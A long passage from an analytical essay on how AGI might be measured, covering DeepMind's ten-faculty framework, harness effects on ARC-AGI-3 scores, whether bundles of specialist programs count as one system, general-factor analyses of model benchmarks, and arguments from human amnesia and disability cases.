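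Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. If lagging means scoring below the median, most people can't match it either. The claim is more plausible for a system that nearly everyone beats on some faculty, and elsewhere they refer to "significant" weaknesses. They are more careful about practical consequences. They expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to do badly in complicated dealings with people, but they say researchers still have to show these links exist.

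A rule with ten pass marks is also sensitive to measurement error. If a system is above the median on all ten faculties, but close enough to it that each test has a 10 percent chance of placing the system below, and the errors are independent, the system has a 65 percent chance of appearing to fail at least one test. Burnell and colleagues therefore want every score to come with an estimate of its uncertainty, which arises partly because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Google DeepMind has since built a benchmark to test for this inconsistency, not to measure the ten faculties. As Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, it has 544 prompts and checks whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time.

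### Benchmarks without a profile

Burnell and colleagues thought that useful benchmarks already existed for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, although many were public and so could be memorised. They saw gaps in tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google's launch post for *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* announced a competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, that offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five abilities and gave entrants a month.

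nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, which measures whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The article is mainly about another winner, which commenters on Hacker News thought was obviously AI-generated. Their criticism doesn't establish whether the benchmark works.

Two entrants have written about their own tests in more detail. The blogger zxsimon, who won the executive functions track, describes Turn Bench in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In Turn Bench's farm games, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes partway through. In one game, Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake,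 concluded "I must finish what I started", and kept building.

Lothian (2026), in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, tested planning with staff rosters. A conventional program can compute the best possible roster, so each model's attempt gets a score from 0 to 100. The average score was 81.5 on small rosters, 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones, which had up to 3,360 slots to fill. GPT-5.4 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 overall (71.4 to 63.1), but Claude scored higher on the large rosters (47.6 to 31.2), a difference that a single planning score would not show.

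Neither test could supply a percentile for a profile, because neither has a proper human baseline. Five people tried Turn Bench and found it easy. Lothian measures how far models fall short of the best possible answer, but not whether an office manager would do better. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a ten-faculty profile of a real system. The closest is *Gubernaut* (2026), which uses the ten headings to describe a control layer that its developers add around a language model. For each faculty, it records details such as whether the developers measured an effect of the layer or the ability comes from the underlying model.

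### The model and the software around it

Testers used to evaluate a model on its own, but now they usually evaluate a product that gives the model standing instructions, tools and sometimes other AI systems to call. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole product, including any built-in tools or modules. Companies often don't disclose a product's components, and testers may not be able to separate them. A score for the bare model would also be a poor guide to how the product performs in use.

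They admit that this awkwardly makes the intelligence that testers attribute to a model depend on the harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 show how large this effect can be. ARC Prize runs each model in a standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. It now also reports results from a second harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. The table combines ARC Prize's scores for GPT-6 Astra with those that Faisal (2026) gives for newer models in *ARC Prize 2026*.

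| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With GPT-6 Astra set to low reasoning effort, the gap was wider still, at 17.5 percent against 98.0. The choice of harness can also change which model leads. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2 percent, well above GPT-6.2 Astra, which gets a perfect score in the other harness. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the second harness because it had found in July that the same two features tripled GPT-5.6's scores (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

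The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the case. Neither harness contains any information about the games, and the second only gives the model back its own earlier thoughts, which is more like letting someone remember what they were thinking a minute ago than giving them a calculator. A third harness, PRO-LONG, is more like a calculator because it lets the model write and run code. ARC Prize treats its results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the people in the human baseline had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

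Other aids change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events. If the system can search the internet, the test measures its ability to search instead of its memory. They would at least give the human participants a search engine too, which makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues would test the system without a search engine, because they regard such aids as "capability contortions" that hide weaknesses. The disagreement is partly about what the score is for. A school choosing a homework assistant needs a score with tools, but someone who wants the system to take over a project whose history no search engine can find needs a score without them.

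The obvious approach is to run the test both ways and publish the difference, as ARC Prize now does with its two harnesses. *Gubernaut* recommends this kind of paired comparison for finding out what one added component changed. It costs about twice as much and works only for components the tester can switch off. Even then, the score depends on the prompt. Zxsimon worried that models might not be performing at their best on Turn Bench, and would ideally test each one with many different prompts and report a range.

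"Built-in" is also a loose word, since a company can build in whatever it likes. Lothian finds the best roster with OR-Tools, a free software library, so a product that included OR-Tools could score close to 100 on this test of planning. It would still need real ability to turn a written request into the right constraints, but the library would do the planning.

### Why any bundle can pass

Taken to its limit, whole-system testing makes the one-system requirement exclude almost nothing. The box with Rook, Reader and Rover needs only a dispatcher, a switch that starts the right specialist for each test. If such a box counts as one system, then whenever every test has some program that passes it, adding a dispatcher to those programs makes one system that passes them all.

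The trick needs a finite list of tests and a way to tell them apart, and a published battery provides both. Earlier designers anticipated the problem. Newell demanded a single system, Simpson and Twardy warned about collections of subroutines, and the Metaculus questions include a "unified" clause. DeepMind's framework is more vulnerable because it counts built-in modules as part of the system and disregards how the system works. Burnell and colleagues also want tasks that isolate one faculty, so that a low score points to a particular weakness, but this makes the trick easier because a specialist can supply an isolated ability. The framework's composite faculties and private tasks make it harder.

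The one-system requirement needs a further condition to exclude anything. Five candidate conditions can each be tested on the box that contains Rook, Reader and Rover.

**The system reads the instructions itself.** This was Newell's condition, and it excluded nearly every program of the twentieth century. It now excludes far fewer systems, because a language model is very good at sending tasks to the right program. Reader could take the instructions, recognize that they concern chess and call Rook. The condition is harder to satisfy when the instructions alter a familiar task. If the box is told to play chess under the rule that whoever loses all their pieces first wins, Reader may understand the rule, but Rook will still protect its queen.

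**The system explains its own answers.** A fluent explanation is not enough, because Rover can leave notes for Reader to put into sentences. In a better test, the judge asks the system to predict how it would play if the bishop stood one square to the left, then moves the bishop and lets the system play. If Reader has been inventing reasons for Rook's moves, the prediction will often be wrong. Zxsimon suggests a similar check on confidence, letting the model bet on its answers and comparing the bets with its stated confidence. But a mismatch doesn't prove that the system is two programs. Claude Haiku is one model, and it correctly described its mistake with the farm while continuing to make it.

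**The system carries learning from one task to another.** Suppose the judge mentions in a story that the bridge at Millbrook has collapsed, and an hour later asks for the quickest route across the county. The box fails if only Reader has the information about the bridge. Its builders could fix this with a shared notebook that every specialist consults, although Rover would also need to be able to use a fact written in ordinary English. Requiring the system to carry over a *skill* would be much stricter, and unnecessarily so. Psychologists have generally found that practice at one skill does little for people's performance at unrelated ones, and we still count each person as one system.

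**The system does tasks that need several abilities at once.** Mueller's challenge scenarios required this, and so do DeepMind's composite faculties. Specialists that pass messages to one another can meet this condition if the messages are good enough for whatever combination of abilities a task needs. If Rook, Reader and Rover could cooperate on any combination of chess, stories and routes that a judge invented, I see little reason to deny that they would form one system for those purposes, though one with a small range.

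**The system handles tasks that nobody built a specialist for.** This is the most demanding of the five, because the dispatcher has no specialist to send these tasks to. It is also close to the definition in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which treats general intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills rather than performance on particular tasks.

But new questions of a familiar type are not enough. Every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 is new to the solver, yet Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, solved 35.69 percent of the set behind the public leaderboard. The model is tiny by current standards and presumably could not do an unrelated task such as discussing a sonnet. Its builders could prepare it for that kind of puzzle without knowing the individual puzzles. The kind of task therefore has to be new as well, so somebody has to keep inventing new kinds. Ng's test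 does this by giving the machine a job that the judge has not revealed beforehand.

GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in the PRO-LONG harness complicates the idea of a specialist. In a maze game with guards, it wrote itself a program for finding its way, then one for combat, and then another to predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize found that it built a custom set of tools for each game. By the end, the box held a set of small programs that were useless for anything else, which looks very like the arrangement that Mueller wanted to exclude. The difference is that no developer had put them there. Astra had worked out what the game required and made them. A tester should therefore object to specialists that people prepared before the test, not to specialists as such. If the machine can make its own whenever it needs them, they are evidence of generality. (The same idea works on a smaller scale.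 The first milestone prize in the ARC-AGI-3 competition went to "The Duck", a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python code, as ARC Prize reports.)

The first, fourth and fifth conditions work best together. A tester gives the system written instructions for a kind of task that its developers did not foresee and that mixes several abilities, then repeats this with other kinds of task. A system that keeps passing has whatever integration the tasks require. The tester does not need to examine its internal workings, which suits DeepMind's framework because it disregards mechanisms. However, a fixed list of tests, however long, is not enough on its own.

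### Brains have parts too

Burnell and colleagues answer worries about modules by pointing out that the human brain also has connected systems with different functions, and we still regard a person as one system. This is a good reply to anyone who would disqualify a machine merely for having parts, but it doesn't show that every set of parts makes one system. The parts of a brain develop together, share what they learn and can combine for tasks that none of our ancestors faced, while Rook, Reader and Rover do none of these things.

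Brains also provide a check on the conditions themselves, because a condition that healthy people fail can't be necessary for general intelligence. The condition about explanations does worst on this check. In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of his brain. They showed a chicken's claw to the half that controlled his speech and a snowy scene to the other half, and asked him to choose related pictures. One hand chose a chicken and the other a shovel. When asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking half of his brain had not seen the snow, so it made up a reason, much as Reader might for Rook. He was still intelligent and could follow instructions and take on new tasks. People with intact brains also often give wrong reasons for their choices,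 with no sign that they are guessing.

### GPT-5's router

The best-known result on the AGI score is GPT-5's 57 percent. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the version in ChatGPT had a fast model, a slower model that reasoned at length, and a router that chose between them based on factors such as the question's difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, which leaves that choice to the router. So although they want to exclude outside aids, they scored a product rather than a single model, which brings their approach closer to DeepMind's than their stated principles suggest.

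One way to tell whether GPT-5 was a bundle is to imagine removing a part. Without Rook, the box with three specialists could not play chess at all but would be just as good at everything else. Without its reasoning model, GPT-5 would have done worse on hard questions in many subjects, but it would not have lost any subject. The router chose how much thought to give a question, and either model could at least attempt nearly anything in text.

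GPT-5 also does fairly well on the conditions. Both models could read their own instructions and use facts from earlier in a conversation. A user who asked for the reasons behind an answer might have got them from a different model than the one that gave it, but we have just seen that this condition is too strict for people. The router could also send a difficult question to the fast model by mistake, and a tester would be right to count that error against the whole system. GPT-5's real failures were that it kept nothing from one session to the next and was poor at unfamiliar puzzles. I would call it one system that was not yet general, and putting it all in a single model would not have fixed either weakness.

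### Teams of agents

By 2026 many AI products were teams of agents, in which a lead agent divided a job into parts, gave them to other agents, and combined the results. Whether such a team undermines the one-system requirement depends on its members. If they are all copies of one model with different instructions, any member could take the whole battery by itself, so the team is not a bundle of specialists. If one member can only read X-rays and another can only write contracts, the team is a bundle of specialists like Rook, Reader and Rover, and it needs the same tests with unfamiliar, mixed tasks.

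A team of copies does raise a separate question about what to compare it with. Suppose one agent has a 20 percent chance of solving a problem, and a tester lets twenty copies try it. If their attempts are independent and the lead agent can recognise a correct answer, the team will succeed 99 percent of the time. Real copies tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. The adults in DeepMind's baseline work alone and presumably get one attempt each. Ranking the team against them by percentile would be misleading in the same way as allowing a search engine in a memory test. Burnell and colleagues' rule about equal conditions suggests giving the tasks to groups of people as well.

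That would be expensive, and it isn't clear how large the groups should be. Copying an agent costs so much less than hiring a person that it would hardly be natural to compare equal numbers of each. Matching the groups by time or budget would give different answers again. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists measuring how groups of agents improve with more computing power as one of the field's big open problems. Until researchers agree on how to measure this, a profile of a team should at least come with a profile of one member working alone.

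## Whether a machine's scores on different tests reflect one general ability

A full profile of ten faculties, with private tasks and a large human sample for each, is slow and expensive to produce. If machines' abilities rose and fell together, testers could skip most of this work, because scores on a few tests could predict the rest.

Testers can infer more from one test score about another when the two tests are more strongly correlated. If two tests correlate at 0.5, about the average for people, knowing someone's score on one reduces the typical error in guessing the other by only 13 percent, compared with 56 percent at a correlation of 0.9.

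### How the analysis works

A factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying quantities that would account for the correlations among many tests. Krakauer used a close relative of it, principal component analysis, which has six steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Krakauer collected 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but 58 percent of the cells were empty. The main analysis therefore uses the 19 models with scores on all of five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.
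2. Put the columns on a common scale. From each score, subtract the average for that test, then divide by the test's standard deviation, so that every column has a variance of 1.
3. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. Five tests make ten pairs.
4. Find the general factor, the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models when the squares of the weights add up to 1. Krakauer's weights were nearly equal (0.44 to 0.46), so it was close to a plain average.
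5. Divide the variance of the sum by the total variance. The five columns have a total variance of 5 and the sum had a variance of 4.50, so the general factor accounted for 90 percent.
6. Shuffle the scores within each column many times and repeat the calculation, to see what chance would produce. With 19 models and five unrelated tests, the first factor would typically account for about a third.

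### What the studies found

In an early large study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) downloaded scores for 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance in scores, although this figure comes from a statistical model they chose after their planned one failed.

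The correlations are high partly because machines don't get tired and can take very long tests, so luck affects their scores less. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests also overlapped. Nine of the 12 came from the 57-subject knowledge test in Barnett's forecasting question, and none of the 12 measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac accept that this may have inflated the general factor. They call it "artificial general ability" and avoid the term AGI.

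Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the tasks still correlated at 0.56 on average, so these abilities were not independent.

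*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) again found one factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The paper attributes this partly to a fault in the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. A battery as varied as DeepMind's might well produce a weaker factor.

### Shoe sizes and release dates

Scores on nearly any two tests will correlate across a mixture of old and new language models, because newer and larger models, trained with more computing power, tend to do better at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary among children aged four to fourteen, because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

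Ilić and Gignac found that a model's number of parameters, its adjustable internal settings, correlated at 0.54 with its general ability, which accounts for about 29 percent of the differences in ability between models. Total computing power may explain more, because it also reflects the amount of training data.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time. For each test, he fitted a straight line to scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The general factor then accounted for 77 percent of the variance instead of 90, so improvement in newer models does not fully explain the factor. But the method does not correct for training compute, which can differ greatly between models released in the same month. Companies also train their models on much of the same text and aim for high scores on the same benchmarks.

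A factor that came entirely from computing power would still help a tester predict scores, as long as companies kept making models in the same way. The prediction would fail for a model trained mostly on programming.

### The strongest models alone

People testing for AGI will mainly be interested in frontier models, the strongest available at a given time. These models are fairly similar in age and size, so a factor that reflected only differences in age and size should shrink among them. Krakauer grouped the models by release date and analysed four of the tests, leaving out graduate-level science.

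| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the general factor began to break up when the first reasoning models appeared, with a second factor separating deep search from broad recall, but he says four models are too few to confirm this. Four models are also too few to show that any general factor remains, because even four unrelated tests would by chance produce a first factor that explained about 60 percent of the variance.

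The correlation would probably have fallen even if all the scores still reflected one general ability. If two tests correlate at 0.9 across all models, they will correlate at about 0.46 within a group whose scores on the first test are a quarter as spread out. Easy tests lower the correlation further, since the difference between 91 and 93 percent is mostly noise. To find out whether the factor persists at the frontier, researchers would need a few dozen frontier models and tests hard enough to separate them.

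Krakauer's other evidence of specialisation is weaker than it looks. After he subtracts the general factor from the five test scores, seven of the ten correlations between the remainders are negative, and the average is −0.24. But arithmetic alone produces almost all of this average. Because the factor weights the tests nearly equally, each model's five remainders add up to almost zero, so a model that is above its own general level on some tests must be below it on others. With five tests, this forces the average correlation to about −1/4, whatever the models are like. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlate at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53, which suggests some narrower groups of abilities beneath the general one.

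### What a general factor cannot show

Even a perfect general factor would not show that any one system's abilities work together. Suppose a company sells the box containing Rook, Reader and Rover in basic, standard and premium versions, and each step up improves all three programs by the same amount. Across the three versions, scores for chess, stories and routes would correlate perfectly and one factor would account for all the variance, even though the three programs in each box share nothing.

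A general factor also ranks systems without showing whether any of them would pass. Humanity's Sixth Sense tests the ability to infer things from pictures and videos, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. *Import AI 476* (Clark, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6 percent, the best of any model and about twice the score of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Anyone who knew the two models' general standing could have predicted that order. But people scored 93.1 percent, and a ranking of models would not have shown how far Astra was behind them.

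Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its index of combined benchmarks, but neither met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* A few tests may therefore be enough to choose the better of two models, but when a standard requires a model to pass every part, evaluators still have to test every part.

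### Whether human norms apply to machines

Comparing a machine's abilities with people's also requires measurement invariance, which means that a score must mean the same thing in both groups. Long arithmetic word problems lack this property if some test-takers are still learning the language, because they will score lower than native speakers who are no better at arithmetic. Psychologists usually check first whether the same tests group together in both populations, then whether each test is as closely related to the underlying ability in one population as in the other, and finally whether test-takers of equal ability get the same average scores in both.

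Ilić and Gignac's results suggest that language models may fail at the first stage. They originally planned to sort the 12 tests under four abilities from CHC theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. When they fitted this human pattern to the 591 models, two of the four abilities had negative variances, which is impossible. The version that did fit had a general factor and, beneath it, only one group, which combined knowledge with reading.

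Some of the individual correlations are just as odd. Two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test correlated at only 0.35, while knowledge of law, ethics and philosophy correlated at 0.99 with knowledge of a mix of subjects that included marketing and computer security. These results are not conclusive, because Ilić and Gignac did not give the same tests to people and may have assigned some tests to the wrong abilities.

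Human norms can also fail in a simpler way, because full marks on a knowledge test suggest good reasoning in a person but not in a language model. In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025), eight models all got full marks on a 50-question knowledge test, which shows only that they knew the answers. The questions were probably easy for anything trained on much of the web. The paper instead presents the result as an almost impossible coincidence, but its calculation assumes that the models answered by tossing a coin.

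DeepMind's percentiles accurately describe who did better on a set of tasks. But concluding that a machine at the 80th percentile in reasoning has the same ability as a person at that percentile requires evidence of measurement invariance, meaning that the tests measure the same ability in machines and people.

### Skill and the speed of learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, has a more basic objection to batteries. He argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data without giving a system any general ability to reason. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Suppose two people speak equally good Spanish, one after six months of lessons and the other after six years. They would get the same mark on a Spanish test, but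 we would expect the first to learn Turkish faster.

A longer battery is harder to prepare a system for, but a company with enough data can train the system for every part. The 960-line program that passed IQ tests is an extreme case of such preparation, because its programmer supplied all of the skill and the program learned nothing.

The ARC tests are designed to limit the advantage of prior knowledge. Their puzzles need no language or facts, only basic notions such as what an object is. ARC-AGI-2 includes only puzzles that at least two members of the public solved without training, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

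ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency more directly. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public try the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, a system scores 100 percent only if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

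Machines improved quickly on both tests in 2026. Faisal reports that the winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition, which requires entries to run offline, rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in December 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, the best verified score rose from 0.51 percent in March to 7.78 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored over 60 percent in September.

When Astra could keep its earlier reasoning, it used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. By ARC Prize's own measure, a machine now learns these games more efficiently than a typical person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games.

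The measure counts only what happens during the game, though. Chollet's definition also accounts for what the player knew beforehand, and Astra trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People have years of experience handling objects and playing games, and nobody has a good way to compare the two kinds of prior knowledge.

ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. According to Faisal, its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will require systems to come up with new ideas.

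### One family of puzzles

Chollet's objection applies to his own tests too, because teams can build systems specialized for a familiar type of puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* describes competitive results from networks with only 7 million parameters and no earlier training on other material. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each.

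*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a much stronger system, which scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes these scores to many separate design and training choices, none of them decisive alone. The system did not train on the test games, so it had to learn their rules as it played. But Frieder designed its working methods for these two competitions, and the scores don't show how it would do at anything else.

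Supporters of test batteries can reply that one family of puzzles is narrow, and that a broad battery of held-out tasks tests how a system handles new problems in many fields. Astra's results support them. It learns unfamiliar grid games faster than most people, but it gets nearly half the questions wrong about what an everyday scene implies.

Chollet's argument still exposes a gap in most batteries, which record whether a system succeeded but not how much experience it needed. DeepMind's framework counts learning as one faculty out of ten, whereas Chollet thinks it is what tests in every field should measure. Testers could apply ARC-AGI-3's method more widely. In Ng's test, for example, a judge could count how many calls a system takes before it handles complaints as well as a person does, and then how many invoices it needs to see before it can keep a company's books. With such counts for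 enough systems and kinds of work, researchers could run a factor analysis to find out whether speed of learning is also one general ability.

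## The case that general intelligence needs no complete set of passes

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. They answered yes. A few months earlier GPT-5 had earned full marks on only two of the ten abilities in the AGI score, so their answer depends on rejecting the rule that a system must pass every part.

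Chen and colleagues start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do *almost* all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. They refine this into breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with strong performance in each. Erika Johnson, writing for UC San Diego, lists four things that they say it does not require:

- perfection, since few people know everything even about their own speciality
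- universality, since nobody can do every cognitive task
- similarity to people, since the human brain is only one possible design
- superintelligence, since a machine can be as intelligent as people without surpassing them

The point about universality applies most directly to batteries, but it doesn't refute them, because Hendrycks and colleagues require a machine to reach a certain level on ten broad abilities, not to do every cognitive task. A historian who can't follow a proof in number theory may still be good at arithmetic. A better objection is that most people would fail even this requirement, since only about 1 person in 11 would beat the median on all ten tests if the tests were fairly correlated.

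### Evidence that adds up

Chen and colleagues think any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary, but that we can recognise clear cases without one, such as people, who have it, and pocket calculators, which don't. They don't offer a better test in place of the battery. "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates", they write, in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* They arrange the evidence in a "cascade" of three levels.

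| Level | Evidence | Had models reached it by February 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing Test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | No, but few people have either |

AI has since made a lot of progress towards the third level in mathematics. The LessWrong writer djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November.

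The cascade's weakness is that it records only successes. A system that forgot everything overnight could still reach the top level, and the table would not show the problem, whereas a battery with a memory test would.

Chen and colleagues add that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for language models. This is true, but we have a good reason for doing so. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, argues that the fact that a human being produced an answer without help from a phone is itself relevant evidence. He compares this to judging at a glance whether something in a grocery store is real fruit, which works well until you learn that people have been making convincing imitations. Human abilities also correlate with one another, which supports his argument because testers can't assume the same correlations in a machine. Fairness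 requires one definition of general intelligence for people and machines, but we may need more evidence that a machine meets it.

Using more resources than a person doesn't rule out general intelligence in a machine, just as airplanes fly despite using far more fuel than birds. A commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) thinks comparing machines with people is unfair to people, because machines have data, energy and memory that no person has. The commenter likens it to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. That is a reasonable complaint about efficiency.

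### People who fail a part

The best argument against requiring a pass on every part is that the rule would exclude some people with disabilities. On the AGI score, a blind person would lose the points for visual processing and a deaf person those for auditory processing. The rule would imply that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from the age of 19 months, lacked general intelligence, even though she earned a degree from Radcliffe College and wrote several books.

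Memory is harder to set aside than a sense, which one might call only a way of getting information into the mind. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from H.M., a young motor winder with severe epilepsy. The operation destroyed part of his hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories of events. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes an examination in April 1955 in which H.M. gave the date as March 1953. He also denied that anyone had spoken to him, though he had just been talking to another doctor.

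After the operation, H.M.'s IQ was 112, slightly above his earlier score of 104, and he showed no loss of perception, abstract thinking or reasoning on a long series of tests. On the memory tests, he scored zero for hard word pairs and did not improve with practice. Once he turned to a new task, he could not recall the previous one. Scoville and Milner concluded that his general intelligence was unimpaired. According to *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*, he still had an IQ of 112 in his early seventies.

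They also tested other patients after similar operations. An average person scores about 100 on both measures.

| Patient | IQ | Memory quotient |
|---|---|---|
| H.M. | 112 | 67 |
| D.C., a doctor | 122 | 70 |
| M.R., with a milder memory loss | 123 | 81 |
| I.S., whose operation spared the hippocampus | 122 | 125 |

D.C. drew a dog and an elephant for the examiner, and half an hour later did not recognise the drawings as his own.

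H.M.'s IQ scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because IQ tests mostly measure what people learned long ago or can work out on the spot. The examiners measured the ability to form new memories on a separate scale, so his IQ scores would hardly show that he had lost it. But he could also understand the instructions for unfamiliar tasks and reason through them, so it would be strange to class him with Deep Blue as a narrow specialist.

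These cases don't show that a system can fail any number of parts and still be generally intelligent. Some generally intelligent people lack sight, some lack hearing, and some lack lasting memory, but it doesn't follow that a generally intelligent person could lack all three, just as having a separate program for each test doesn't mean that one program can pass them all. It is also hard to imagine a generally intelligent person who can't reason about new problems at all, so that part of a battery may be necessary even if others are not.

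### Making allowances

A defender of the rule that general intelligence requires passing every test can let a blind person take the same tests by ear or by touch. Burnell and colleagues already accept that a system may not need every sense. This accommodation works for Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, provided that the tester excuses only the missing senses and still tests the thinking that goes with them. A text-only model could then skip the pictures, but GPT-5 could not, because it receives pictures and reasons poorly about them.

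Chen and colleagues also argue that general intelligence doesn't require a body. They point out that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and was no less intelligent for it. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, objects that they define general intelligence by what people can do, yet call it an anthropocentric bias to count tasks that involve movement. Another commenter there, Will Conner, adds that Hawking was an embodied human being who acted on his own initiative, unlike a brain in a vat. Hawking's case shows that general intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but it doesn't show that general intelligence can develop without a body.

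Such an allowance doesn't help H.M., because he had no other way to form a lasting memory. A notebook would help, but Hendrycks and colleagues ban external aids from their memory tests. His memory quotient of 67 could clear a very low pass mark, since it beats about 1 person in 70 if the scores are distributed like IQs, but he would still fail any test that asked about a task he had already finished. And if the tester excuses him from memory tests because he fails them, any system could pass by being excused from the parts it fails.

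### Losing an ability and never having it

H.M. grew up with a normal memory for events and lost it as an adult, whereas a language model never had one. That difference isn't enough to explain why he would count as intelligent and the model would not, because some people who have had severe amnesia since infancy still develop normal intelligence. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) describes 18 patients with early damage to the hippocampus. Their average IQ was 95, within the normal range, and their reading, writing and arithmetic were normal, but their average memory quotient was 61, against 108 for a comparison group.

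These patients forget birthday parties and family holidays, but they still form lasting memories of new facts and keep up with the news. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* contrasts them with a woman who lost the function of her hippocampus at 40 and was then poor at learning new words and the names of newly famous people. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* adds that in the first three cases of developmental amnesia, the hippocampus still had 43 to 61 percent of its normal volume, although a loss that large may mean that nearly all its neurons were gone.

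A language model is more like H.M. It has a large store of knowledge from before a certain date, but once a conversation ends, it retains nothing from after that date. On Daily Nous, David Duffy similarly compares language models to people with memory disorders, who he thinks can still be generally intelligent.

The history of a deficit is therefore weak evidence about whether someone is intelligent now, though it is useful to a tester. Doctors examining H.M. knew what he had been like before the operation and what most people can do. If a machine has always lacked an ability, a tester has no earlier state to compare it with and must check whether other abilities are missing too.

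### Which failures matter

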